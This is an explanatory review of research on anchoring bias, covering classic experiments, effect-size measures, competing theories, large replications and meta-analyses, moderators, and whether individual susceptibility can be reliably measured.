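# How widespread is anchoring bias? The evidence from laboratory and field

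## What is anchoring, and how is it measured?

Anchoring is the tendency of numerical judgements to shift towards a number presented beforehand. When people guess a quantity they do not know, those who are first shown a high number usually guess higher than those who are first shown a low one. The number is the anchor, and the shift is the anchoring effect. Psychologists have studied the effect since about 1970, mostly with general-knowledge questions. Researchers in law, business and economics have since looked for it in decisions with real consequences, where the anchor might be the asking price of a house or the sentence that a prosecutor demands.

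Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, a review of the early research, found that "anchoring" was used to mean an experimental procedure, the result of that procedure and the mental process behind the result. Strictly, an anchoring effect is the result, in which judgements end up closer to the anchor than they otherwise would. Researchers disagree about the mental process, but they can measure the effect without knowing which process produces it.

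### The wheel-of-fortune experiment

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to estimate various percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that were African countries. For each question, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it.

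The median estimate (the middle one when the estimates are put in order) was 25 per cent in the group that saw the number 10 and 45 per cent in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accurate answers did not reduce the effect.

According to *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, the experimenters had secretly rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. This let them give everyone in a group the same anchor. The logic of the experiment still holds because neither number had anything to do with Africa or the United Nations.

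### The standard procedure and its variants

Most later experiments copy these two steps. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) gives an example in which some participants are asked first whether the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than 800 metres, and then how tall it is. Other participants get 100 metres instead of 800. The first question, called the comparative question, ensures that people attend to the anchor and compare it with the thing they are about to judge.

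Experimenters often choose anchors with the help of a calibration group, a separate set of people who answer the same questions without any anchor. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack recommend anchors one standard deviation above and below that group's mean estimate. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely answers spread. They also advise telling participants that a device like a wheel of fortune picked the numbers, so that nobody takes them for hints.

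Some experiments leave out the comparative question. In one that Mussweiler and colleagues describe, estate agents valued a house from a ten-page booklet that included the listing price among many other items. The price was $83,900 in some booklets and $65,900 in others, and agents who saw the higher price gave higher valuations. In another experiment, students copied out five pages of words or of numbers between 4421 and 4579, then estimated how many students at their university would get cancer in the next 40 years. Those who had copied the numbers gave higher estimates.

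In other studies the participants supply the anchor themselves. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka will probably think of water, which freezes at 0°C, and go down from there. Tversky and Kahneman also tested this kind of anchoring by giving high-school students five seconds to estimate a product, which one group saw as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and another as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. Five seconds is enough for the first few multiplications, which give a much larger number in the descending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one, while the right answer is 40,320.

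Comparing a high-anchor group with a low-anchor group can show that anchors affect estimates, but not whether both anchors do. To test that, researchers add a control group that sees no anchor. Such a group can be hard to arrange outside the laboratory. In *Fooling with facts*, Yasseri and Reher (2019) ran their experiment inside a mobile game in which players predict everyday outcomes, such as the length of a flight from Toronto to Paris. Every player saw one hint, the duration of the previous week's flight. Players who chose to unlock a second hint were shown, at random, either the longest or the shortest flight of a ten-day period. The control group was the players who saw only the first hint, so they had also seen a number, and they were in that group because they had chosen not to unlock the second hint. Neither problem affects the comparison between players shown the longest flight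 and players shown the shortest.

People can also serve as their own controls. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* uses a procedure in which participants estimate a quantity with no anchor, answer a comparative question whose anchor is their first estimate multiplied by something between 0.2 and 1.8, and then estimate again. The score is how far they moved toward the anchor, as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the anchor. The researchers removed every score below 0 or above 1, about an eighth of all observations, so the average excludes any movement away from the anchor.

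Finally, an experiment can use more than two anchors. Bahník had 512 participants use a simulated slot machine to generate a new number between 1 and 1,000 for each of 13 objects before they judged the objects' sizes in metres. Spreading anchors over the whole range makes it possible to measure how estimates rise with the anchor.

Chapman and Johnson warn that similar effects from different procedures may not be the same phenomenon. The warning applies to any attempt to combine the evidence, because a study using any of these procedures can be called an "anchoring study."

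### Kinds of anchor, and when a shift is a bias

Anchors differ in how relevant they are to the right answer. An informative anchor, such as the listing price of a house, carries information about the answer, or a reasonable person could think it does. A random anchor comes from a chance event, such as a die roll or a draw from an urn. An incidental anchor is a number in the surroundings that nobody asks the person to consider. The numbers in the cancer experiment come close to being incidental, although the students had to copy them down.

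Many experiments use anchors that fall between the informative and the random. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which pooled the raw data of 96 anchoring studies, has a category for anchors that the experimenter states without explanation, such as "Was the telephone invented before or after 1830?" The experimenter may have picked 1830 arbitrarily, but the participant cannot know that and may reasonably assume that the date is close to the truth. This makes such anchors more like informative ones than the experimenters may have intended.

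A shift towards an anchor is a bias only when the anchor gives no good reason for the shift. Chapman and Johnson imagine somebody who has inherited an antique chair and wants to value it. Starting from the price of a very similar chair in slightly better condition and taking a little off is sensible. The same method leads to a mistake if the person starts from a chair that is worth thousands more because its designer signed it, and fails to allow for the missing signature.

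For this reason Chapman and Johnson prefer experiments with plainly uninformative numbers. In one experiment they cite, participants considered a figure made from their own phone numbers, then estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. A phone number is no evidence of that date, so any effect on the estimates is a bias, and the experimenter does not have to work out how large an effect would have been justified.

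When an anchor is informative, researchers have to work out how much of its effect is error, or design the experiment to avoid the problem. In the multiplication experiment, both groups saw the same eight numbers, so a difference in information cannot explain why their answers differed. The flight experiment does not rule out that explanation, because a player who knows the longest recent flight but not the shortest has some reason to guess high. Yasseri and Reher attribute the effect to "irrational reliance" on the first information received, but although the hints moved people's guesses a long way, the results do not show how much of that movement was error.

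### Three measures of size

The anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, sets the movement of the estimates against the distance between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median estimate of high-anchor group − median estimate of low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the United Nations experiment, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. (Mussweiler and colleagues call 25 and 45 means, but the 1974 article reports them as medians, which the formula requires.) The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the two medians were as far apart as the anchors. It normally falls between the two. The mean index in the mobile-game experiment was 0.61. On the Paris flight, where the two second hints were 28 minutes apart, an index of 0.61 would mean that the groups' median predictions were about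 17 minutes apart.

With a control group, the index can describe one anchor at a time:

index for one anchor = (median estimate of anchored group − median estimate of control group) ÷ (anchor − median estimate of control group)

The control median has to come from people's own estimates. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* surveyed people who could not estimate the prevalence of these diseases unaided, and used an official figure in place of the control median. An index calculated from an official figure combines the anchor's effect with any errors people already had in their beliefs.

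The second measure, the standardised mean difference, sets the shift against the ordinary disagreement between people. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual form, Cohen's d:

d = (mean of high-anchor group − mean of low-anchor group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

pooled standard deviation = √( ((n₁ − 1) × SD₁² + (n₂ − 1) × SD₂²) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

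Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and SD₁ and SD₂ their standard deviations. Small samples make d come out slightly too large, and a variant called Hedges' g corrects for this:

g = d × (1 − 3 ÷ (4 × (n₁ + n₂) − 9))

With 20 participants in total, the correction reduces d by about 4 per cent; with 200 it hardly matters. By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, though Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary. More concretely, at d = 0.8 a random person from the high-anchor group will give a higher estimate than a random person from the other group about 71 times in 100, provided that the answers in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width.

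Unlike the index, d depends on how much estimates vary within each group. Suppose that the mean estimates in the United Nations experiment also differed by 20 points. If the standard deviation within the groups was 20, d would be 1. If it was 40, d would be 0.5. The index would be 0.36 in both cases.

The third measure, the correlation r, captures how closely responses follow the anchors from one participant to the next. It suits experiments like Bahník's, with many different anchors. Writing x for each participant's anchor, y for the response, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages:

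r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in responses that is associated with the anchor, so an r of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the variation. However, r doesn't measure how much responses change with the anchor. Responses that always rise by exactly one metre for every hundred metres of anchor have a correlation of 1. Bahník instead reported the size of the change, with estimates about 234 metres higher at an anchor of 1,000 than at an anchor of 1.

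When there are only two groups, d can be converted into r. For large groups of equal size, r is approximately d ÷ √(d² + 4), so a d of 0.8 corresponds to an r of about 0.37. Statisticians who pool many studies use such conversions to put the results on a common scale.

### Why would a number pull a judgement?

Röseler and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no theory of anchoring was generally accepted. The main theories differ on whether the anchor influences people while they search memory, while they settle on an answer, or while they turn that answer into a figure on a scale.

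Insufficient adjustment is the oldest explanation, and the one Tversky and Kahneman proposed. People start at the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who starts at 65 per cent therefore stops at the upper end of the plausible range, and someone who starts at 10 per cent stops at the lower end.

Mussweiler and Strack proposed selective accessibility, the theory that anchoring arises from what people recall. To answer the comparative question, people consider whether the true value might equal the anchor, which brings to mind facts consistent with it. With an anchor of 65 per cent, for example, they may recall that Africa is a huge continent. Those facts are still easy to recall when they make their own estimate.

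According to scale distortion theory, an anchor changes how large or small other numbers seem, but not how people picture the object they are judging. After someone considers an anchor of 800 metres, 300 metres seems small, so they give a higher estimate of the Eiffel Tower's height even though their mental picture of it hasn't changed.

The remaining explanation is that participants treat the anchor as a hint. In ordinary conversation people mention numbers for a reason, so a participant may assume that the experimenter does too and that the answer is near the anchor. On this account, moving towards the anchor can be reasonable.

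## What did the review of four decades of studies find?

Furnham and Boo (2011) reviewed about four decades of experiments in *A literature review of the anchoring effect*. They called anchoring "one of the most robust cognitive heuristics" and saw implications for every kind of decision. Their examples came from general-knowledge questions, probability estimates, court sentences, valuations and purchases, forecasts, negotiations and people's judgements of their own abilities. They also considered whether mood, knowledge, motivation, ability or personality makes some people more susceptible.

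The review is a narrative one, which means it describes the results of the studies in words. A review of this kind can establish that researchers have reported an effect in many settings. For example, if anchors have shifted prison sentences as well as quiz answers, anchoring is not limited to quizzes.

A narrative review cannot establish how often anchoring fails to appear, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect, and reviewers are less likely to cite them. It also cannot give an average effect size, which requires a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many results. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis from 2026, put the average at g = 0.825, which is large by the usual convention.

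A reviewer can also list a domain based on little evidence. In a similar list, Mussweiler and colleagues cite one study each for probability, self-efficacy, gambles and negotiation.

### Nuclear war and anagrams

For probability, the review cites a 1989 study by Scott Plous. Most anchoring questions concern matters people have hardly thought about, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. Plous wanted to know whether anchors would also move opinions on a subject people cared about, so he asked about the likelihood of nuclear war. He asked some people whether the chance of a war was above or below 1 per cent, and others whether it was above or below a figure of 90 per cent or more. People who had considered the low figure then gave lower estimates than people who had considered the high one.

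The result shows that anchors can shift probability estimates on a serious subject. Some of the shift may not have been a mistake, since respondents might have taken 90 per cent as a hint about the right answer.

Cervone and Peake (1986), in *Anchoring, efficacy, and action*, asked people whether they could solve more or fewer anagrams than a certain number, which was high for some and low for others. People who had considered the high number then reported higher self-efficacy, which is a person's belief about how well they can perform a task. The anchor also affected their behaviour, as they kept trying for longer once they started work.

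In the experiments in *What have I just done?*, anchors also shifted people's judgements of their own recent behaviour, even though memory might be expected to protect them from this.

### When does an anchor work?

Chapman and Johnson's earlier review, from 2000, lists conditions that an anchor has to meet, so "robust" does not mean that any number will influence any judgement.

The first is attention. In a variant of the cancer experiment, five pages of sums with large numbers raised people's estimates, but one page did not.

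An anchor also has to be on the same scale as the answer. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked one group of Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up some lakes and preserve the fish, and asked another group whether they would pay $200. Some of these people then estimated how much the average resident would contribute. Their mean estimate was $14 after the low anchor and $36 after the high one. Others estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100, and the anchors made no reliable difference to their answers (24 per cent against 29 per cent).

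An anchor may have less effect when it refers to a different quantity, even if the unit is the same. When Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked about the Brandenburg Gate, a height in metres strongly affected estimates of the gate's height but had a weaker effect on estimates of its width. But the evidence is mixed. In another experiment, people compared a high number with the number of doctors in the phone book and then estimated how many countries belonged to the United Nations. The anchor still raised their estimates, and the effect was not significantly smaller than when the first question had also been about the United Nations.

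Plausibility seems to matter much less. Strack and Mussweiler asked when Einstein first visited the United States, and the absurd anchors 1215 and 1992 had as much effect as 1905 and 1939. There may still be a limit to the effect of extreme anchors. Chapman and Johnson asked people for the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery ticket, using anchors of up to 28 times the ticket's expected value (its average payout). The most extreme anchors still had an effect, but a smaller one in proportion to their size. Mussweiler and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that extremity makes no difference, an example of how easily reviewers can omit a qualification when they summarise findings in words.

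Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment in which the anchoring effect was still visible a week after people had considered the anchor.

Knowing about the effect does not seem to help people much in avoiding it. In a study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, most participants said that the anchor had not influenced them, yet their estimates had moved towards it. Warning people in advance did not work either, even when the experimenters told them which way the anchor would pull. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, compared participants who thought a random anchor was informative with those who did not. Participants who thought it informative showed a larger effect in one experiment and a smaller one in another. In both, the anchor also influenced people who had called it uninformative.

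In their 2000 review, Chapman and Johnson counted four studies of whether financial incentives reduce anchoring. In three of them, paying people for accuracy or according to their answers made no difference. In the fourth, the experimenters paid for accuracy and also posted everyone's scores publicly. Anchoring fell, but the drop just missed statistical significance. Chapman and Johnson concluded that incentives reduce anchoring "very little if at all".

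Counting studies in this way is risky, because a small experiment can easily miss a modest reduction in anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which draws on far more results, links both incentives and measures meant to counter the effect, such as warnings, to weaker anchoring. The early reviewers were right that payment does not eliminate the effect, but they probably underestimated how much it helps.

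### Are some people more susceptible than others?

The evidence that Furnham and Boo had to work with on this question was contradictory, and later studies have not settled it.

Galen Bodenhausen and colleagues reported in 2000 that sad participants were more susceptible to anchoring than those in a neutral mood. Psychologists had expected sadness to weaken anchoring because it tends to make people think more carefully.

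Complete knowledge must matter, since someone who knows the answer has no need to guess, but the effect of partial knowledge is less clear. Mussweiler and colleagues report that a sentencing demand affected experienced judges about as much as it affected law students. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, asked people after a quiz whether they had guessed each answer or estimated it from some knowledge. The guessers' answers were significantly closer to the anchor on two of the 18 questions, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the other 16.

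Research on personality mostly uses the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Todd McElroy and Keith Dowd found in 2007 that people high in openness were more susceptible to anchors. *Relevant information, personality traits and anchoring effect*, a study from management research, linked both openness and agreeableness to less anchoring. However, Cuneyt Eroglu and Keely Croxton had linked agreeableness to more anchoring in 2010.

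Furnham and other colleagues published their own test in 2012. They gave 172 people four anchoring tasks, a Big Five questionnaire and two intelligence tests. The anchors had a significant effect in all four tasks. Neither intelligence test predicted who would follow the anchor, and the only trait that did was extraversion, in one task. Five traits and four tasks make 20 possible relationships, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 will look significant by chance.

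Weber and Röseler count this study among several failed attempts to confirm a link between anchoring and personality. They also cite meta-analyses in which the average relationship with many such traits was indistinguishable from zero. Personality and intelligence may be unrelated to anchoring, or the researchers may never have managed to measure susceptibility to it.

### Can susceptibility be measured?

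To find out who is prone to anchoring, researchers score how closely each person's estimates follow the anchors. The score is useful only if it is reliable, meaning that a person gets much the same score when measured again. Someone who stays close to the anchor when guessing the length of a river should also tend to stay close when guessing the weight of a polar bear. Otherwise, the score mostly reflects how that person happened to answer one question.

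Researchers check this with the interitem correlation, the correlation between people's scores on one question and their scores on another. From its average they can work out the reliability of a whole test, usually expressed as Cronbach's alpha. When the questions vary to a similar degree, the formula is:

alpha = (k × r̄) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

Here k is the number of questions and r̄ is the average interitem correlation. An alpha of 0 means the scores are pure noise, and an alpha of 1 means they contain no noise. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7. Adding questions raises alpha because random errors in individual answers tend to cancel out.

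Unreliable scores hide relationships that exist. The correlation that a researcher can expect to observe between two scores is:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

If the anchoring score has a reliability of 0, the expected correlation is 0, however good the personality questionnaire.

Röseler and colleagues built the Open Anchoring Quest dataset mainly because checking reliability requires individual participants' answers, which published averages do not contain. Its 96 studies contain 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people, who answered 412 different questions. The researchers used openly available data, asked colleagues for more and added their own unpublished studies. They found no difference in the size of the anchoring effect between published and unpublished studies.

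In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) used the 41 studies that had asked each person more than one anchoring question, which together contained over 50,000 estimates by 9,825 people. They scored susceptibility in up to four ways per study, which gave 146 interitem correlations with an average of 0.126. Only 33 were above 0.3, a common minimum for a reliable test, and none of the four scoring methods did much better than the others.

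The typical study in this group had six questions, which give an alpha of about 0.46 at an average correlation of 0.126. If the true correlation between susceptibility and some trait is 0.3, and the trait questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation is about 0.18 with six anchoring questions and about 0.10 with one. A study of 172 people has roughly one chance in four of detecting a correlation of 0.10. Furnham and his colleagues looked at their four tasks separately, so they could easily have missed a real link with personality or intelligence.

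A few studies produced consistent scores, but Röseler and colleagues doubt that those scores measured anchoring. If every anchor in a test is too high, a person who tends to guess high will end up near the anchors and look susceptible, while a person who tends to guess low will look resistant, even if the anchors influenced neither. In most of the studies with high interitem correlations, the people who looked susceptible were those who gave larger numbers in general. The highest correlation, 0.933, came from an experiment in which people priced three hotels at once after seeing a single anchor. Prices given that way would probably correlate whether or not susceptibility to anchoring is a stable trait.

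*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* uses an estimate-and-revise procedure that also gives reliable scores, but Röseler and colleagues left such studies out. They argue that the first estimate is itself an anchor, so a person who doesn't revise it may be resisting the experimenter's number or sticking to their own. This objection is fair, but the scores do seem to measure a person's stable tendency to give up their own estimate for someone else's.

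Weber and Röseler then designed an experiment to make reliability as high as they could. They wrote 18 questions on very different subjects, from the height of the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, to the number of sugar cubes in a bottle of cola, so that nobody could score well just by knowing a lot about one subject. Each participant saw nine high anchors and nine low ones, to account for people who always guess high. The researchers preregistered the study, publicly fixing their hypotheses and analysis before they collected data. They also explained anchoring to the participants and asked them not to let the anchors influence them.

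The researchers discarded one question because of an error in the questionnaire. The anchors had a significant effect on 14 of the other 17, with d between 0.60 and 1.67. (The article's text gives 0.46 as the lower end, but that figure belongs to the discarded question.) The warning had not prevented strong anchoring. Yet alpha was zero for three of the four kinds of score and 0.15 for the fourth. If the 17 questions had correlated as strongly as the average in the larger dataset, alpha would have been about 0.71. The experiment had only 78 participants, so these figures are imprecise, and Weber and Röseler acknowledge that using such varied questions may have lowered the reliability.

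An effect can be strong in a group and still be hard to measure in a person. If an anchor raises everybody's estimate by about 20 points, the difference between groups will be large and easy to replicate. The differences between people will then mostly reflect what each person happens to know about each question, so they will not carry over to the next question.

Röseler and colleagues leave several explanations open. Anchors may affect everyone to about the same degree, susceptibility may change from one moment to the next, or other traits that influence estimates may obscure it. The theories of insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility both imply that some people are consistently more susceptible, because people differ in how far they adjust and in how easily a question brings related facts to mind. Scale distortion theory does not depend on such differences, so evidence that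 they don't exist would support it.

The reliability problem is less serious for mood and incentives than for personality and intelligence. An experimenter can randomly assign people to be paid or unpaid and compare how far the anchors move each group on average, which largely cancels out the noise in individual answers. Averaging also reduces noise in comparisons between professionals and lay people, but the analysis by Röseler and colleagues doesn't address those comparisons because it included no estimates by experts.

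## Does the basic effect replicate, and how large is it on average?

On general-knowledge questions, the anchoring effect replicates about as well as any finding in psychology, and it is large on average. But its size varies widely between settings, and researchers have had more trouble establishing what makes it stronger or weaker.

### The Berkeley questions

The best-known replication borrowed its questions from the 1995 article in which Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the anchoring index. They had asked 156 psychology students at Berkeley about 15 quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi and the height of Mount Everest. Some of the students, the calibration group, estimated each quantity without an anchor. The researchers used the 15th percentile of this group's estimates as the low anchor and the 85th percentile as the high anchor. The other students said whether each quantity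 was more or less than one of the two anchors, then made their own estimate and rated their confidence in it.

This method makes the anchors about equally extreme on every question. It also lets researchers convert any anchored estimate into a percentile of the calibration group, so they can combine answers given in miles, feet and numbers of people.

The median estimate of the Mississippi's length was 800 miles in the calibration group, 300 miles after the low anchor and 1,500 miles after the high one. The river is about 2,300 miles long, so the high anchor made the students' estimates more accurate. Whether an anchor reduces accuracy depends on what people would have guessed without it.

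### Thirty-six samples and four questions

In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) reported the results of the Many Labs project, which tried to replicate 13 psychological findings in 36 samples with a total of 6,344 participants. Twenty-five of the samples came from the United States and the rest from countries including Brazil, Malaysia, Turkey and Poland. Twenty-seven samples were tested in a laboratory and nine online. All participants did the same short tasks on a computer, in an almost entirely random order.

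The project tested anchoring with four of the Berkeley questions. The table gives the standardised mean difference for each, with its 99 per cent confidence interval. The last column gives I², the share of the variation between the samples' results that is due to real differences rather than chance.

| Question | d | 99% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the United States | 2.42 | 2.33 to 2.51 | 40% |
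| Height of Mount Everest | 2.23 | 2.14 to 2.32 | 75% |
| Population of Chicago | 1.79 | 1.71 to 1.87 | 91% |
| Distance from San Francisco to New York | 1.17 | 1.09 to 1.25 | 64% |

The anchors had a significant effect in the expected direction on all four questions in all 36 samples, a total of 144 tests. They shifted estimates of Chicago's population even in a sample from Loyola University Chicago. No other finding in the project replicated as consistently. For example, having paid for the ticket made people significantly keener to sit through a football game in freezing weather in only half of the samples. Two other findings, about the influence of seeing a flag or a picture of money, did not replicate at all.

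All four values of d are larger than the 0.93 that Klein and colleagues give for the original experiment. But they calculated that figure from a correlation averaged over all 15 questions, so the comparison does not show that the effect has grown. The answers to the anchoring questions were so irregularly distributed that the researchers had to revise their planned analysis. The final figures are based on 5,284 to 5,627 participants per question.

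The Many Labs participants were told a true bound before making their estimate, for instance that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, whereas the Berkeley students had to judge whether the true value was above or below the anchor. This change is important because a true bound is information, so it could be reasonable for participants to respond to it.

Taken literally, though, the information should have moved estimates the other way. Knowing that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet rules out only the lowest answers, so it should raise the average guess, if anything. Knowing that Everest is lower than some enormous figure should likewise reduce the average guess. Participants instead guessed low after the low bound and high after the high one. They may have had a reason to do so if they assumed that nobody would mention a bound far from the answer. The result is therefore strong evidence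 that anchors move estimates, but weaker evidence that people are making a mistake when they respond to them.

Röseler and co-authors (2024) also found robust anchoring effects when they repeated three influential experiments with 657 participants in all. Mussweiler and colleagues consider the effect so dependable that they recommend it for classroom demonstrations. They say 20 participants are enough if everyone answers questions with both high and low anchors.

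### The question matters more than the place

The Many Labs results differed little between participants in the United States and abroad, or between those tested in a laboratory and online. They varied much more by question, with d twice as large for the question about babies as for the one about the distance to New York. Asking only one of these questions would have given a misleading idea of the size of the effect.

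In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, a commentary on the project, Monin and Oppenheimer urged researchers to test every effect with several versions of the materials. They also asked journal editors to accept that effect sizes will vary between versions for reasons nobody can explain.

Knowledge is a likely reason here. Few people have any idea how many babies are born in the United States each day, but many Americans know roughly how wide their country is. Klein and colleagues suggest that knowledge may also explain why the results for some questions varied so much between samples. The table fits this suggestion, since results varied least for the question about babies, which hardly anyone anywhere can answer, and most for the one about the population of Chicago.

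The project provides less evidence about people unlike those who usually take part in psychology experiments, because many of its samples consisted of university students and most came from rich Western countries.

### An average of 0.825

The best available estimate of the average effect for anchoring in general comes from *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten. They collected 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high-anchor group with a low-anchor group. The average was g = 0.825, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. They concluded that publication bias was extensive, but that the effect remained large after they adjusted for it.

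If the answers in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a g of 0.825 means that about 80 per cent of the high-anchor group will guess higher than the average member of the low-anchor group. Without an anchoring effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

A g of 0.825 also corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, so the anchor accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The rest comes from other factors, including what people know about the subject.

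The g of 0.825 also translates into a rough anchoring index. Anchors placed as Mussweiler and colleagues recommend are two of the calibration group's standard deviations apart. If the anchored estimates vary about as much as the calibration group's, a difference of 0.825 standard deviations is about 41 per cent of the distance between the anchors. This gives an index of about 0.41, close to the 0.36 from the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

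### What can the average predict?

The confidence interval around 0.825 is narrow because the researchers averaged so many results. It shows how precisely they know the average, not where the next study's result should fall. I² is the important figure for that. It was 93.73 per cent, so almost all of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies, which used different questions, anchors, procedures and participants.

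I² is a proportion, so it does not directly give the range of the effects. In its simplest form it is:

I² = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, and s² is the typical variance that sampling error adds to a single result. An I² of 93.73 per cent means that τ² is about 15 times s².

For example, in a study with 100 people in each group and a g of 0.825, s² is about 0.022. If that were typical, τ would be about 0.57, and about 95 per cent of the true effects would lie between −0.3 and 1.9. The range would be wider if the typical study were smaller and narrower if it were larger, but either way it would include settings where anchors hardly matter and others where they dominate people's answers.

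The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular setting. For example, someone who wants to know how strongly an asking price affects estate agents needs studies of that effect. The average is more useful as evidence that anchoring is common and often strong in the kinds of experiment researchers have chosen to run.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller?

Schley and Weingarten looked for moderators, which are conditions that change the size of an effect, by comparing studies that differed in some respect, such as whether they paid participants for accuracy. But such studies usually differ in other ways too. If the studies that paid have smaller effects, the reason may be payment or something else those studies tend to have in common.

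*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested many of the same conditions in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants. The researchers varied the conditions themselves and compared high with low anchors in each. When chance decides who gets paid, for example, the paid and unpaid groups are alike on average in every other respect, so a difference in anchoring between them is good evidence that payment caused it. The experiment should therefore count for more where it disagrees with the meta-analysis, even though the meta-analysis draws on far more data.

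An earlier version of the meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reported both sets of results together. The two approaches agree on most moderators:

| Condition | Comparing studies | Preregistered experiment |
|---|---|---|
| More extreme anchors | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Less relevant anchors | Smaller effect | Smaller effect |
| Cognitive load | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Debiasing measures | Smaller effect | Smaller effect |
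| More knowledge | Smaller effect | Smaller effect |
| Incentives | Smaller effect | Little or no difference |
| Knowing on which side of the anchor the answer lies | Smaller effect | Little or no difference |

The experimenters also found that it made little or no difference whether the anchor was a precise or a round number, or whether a page break separated the anchor from the estimate.

The result for extreme anchors is unsurprising. If people move a certain fraction of the way towards an anchor, a more distant anchor will move them further, as long as the fraction does not shrink too fast with distance. The size of any anchoring effect therefore depends partly on which anchors the experimenter chooses, and researchers can often get a larger effect by moving the anchors further apart.

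Anchoring also depends on how relevant the anchor is to the answer. In the meta-analysis, effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured a different kind of quantity from the answer, or when it was merely present in the surroundings. The experimenters likewise found weaker anchoring when the anchor gave less information about the answer. In analyses they had not planned in advance, relevance and extremity were the most important of all the conditions.

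One would expect this pattern if people partly treat anchors as hints, but it does not mean that they weigh hints carefully. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, for instance, varied how credible the source of the anchor was and found that credibility did not significantly change the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates.

The evidence on knowledge has a weakness that the table does not show. The experimenters could not assign knowledge at random, so they relied on how much participants said they knew. People who claimed more knowledge were less susceptible to the anchors, but they may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding fits the Many Labs results, where the anchors had the least effect on the most familiar quantity.

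### Warnings and other remedies

The simplest debiasing measure is to warn people about the bias. An experimenter can also ask people to think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong, which psychologists call considering the opposite. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that this technique reduced anchoring. Selective accessibility, the theory that an anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it, would explain this result, because looking for reasons against the anchor brings other facts to mind.

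The meta-analysis and the preregistered experiment both suggest that debiasing reduces anchoring, but warnings have a poor record. Röseler and co-authors tested forewarning in their replications and found no evidence that it changed the effect. People who want to resist an anchor would therefore probably do better to argue against it than simply to remember that anchoring exists.

### Do distracted people anchor more?

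Experimenters create cognitive load by giving people a second mental task, such as remembering a string of digits, while they make their estimates. According to the theory of insufficient adjustment, people start at the anchor and adjust towards a plausible answer. If adjusting takes effort, distracted people should stop sooner and end up closer to the anchor. In the preregistered experiment, load did increase anchoring.

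Several other studies have found no increase in anchoring under cognitive load. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* found that load slightly lowered estimates but did not significantly change the gap between high-anchor and low-anchor answers. Röseler and co-authors also found no effect of load in their replications.

For *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, researchers woke people during the night and gave them estimation tasks. These participants reported putting in less effort than a control group, but the anchors affected both groups to a similar degree in seven of the eight tasks where the experimenter supplied the anchor. In the eighth, about the number of babies born each day, the effect was stronger in the control group.

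In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested the same idea by varying how much time people had to adjust. In four studies with 898 participants, they could not confirm that people with less time gave estimates closer to the anchor.

These results are weaker evidence against an effect of load than they may seem, because detecting a change in an effect takes many more people than detecting the effect itself. If load raised the standardised difference from 0.7 to 0.95, an experiment in which 200 people each gave one estimate would have only about a 14 per cent chance of detecting the increase. With 1,968 people, the chance would be about 76 per cent. Collecting several estimates from each person improves the chance, but a small study can still easily miss a modest change.

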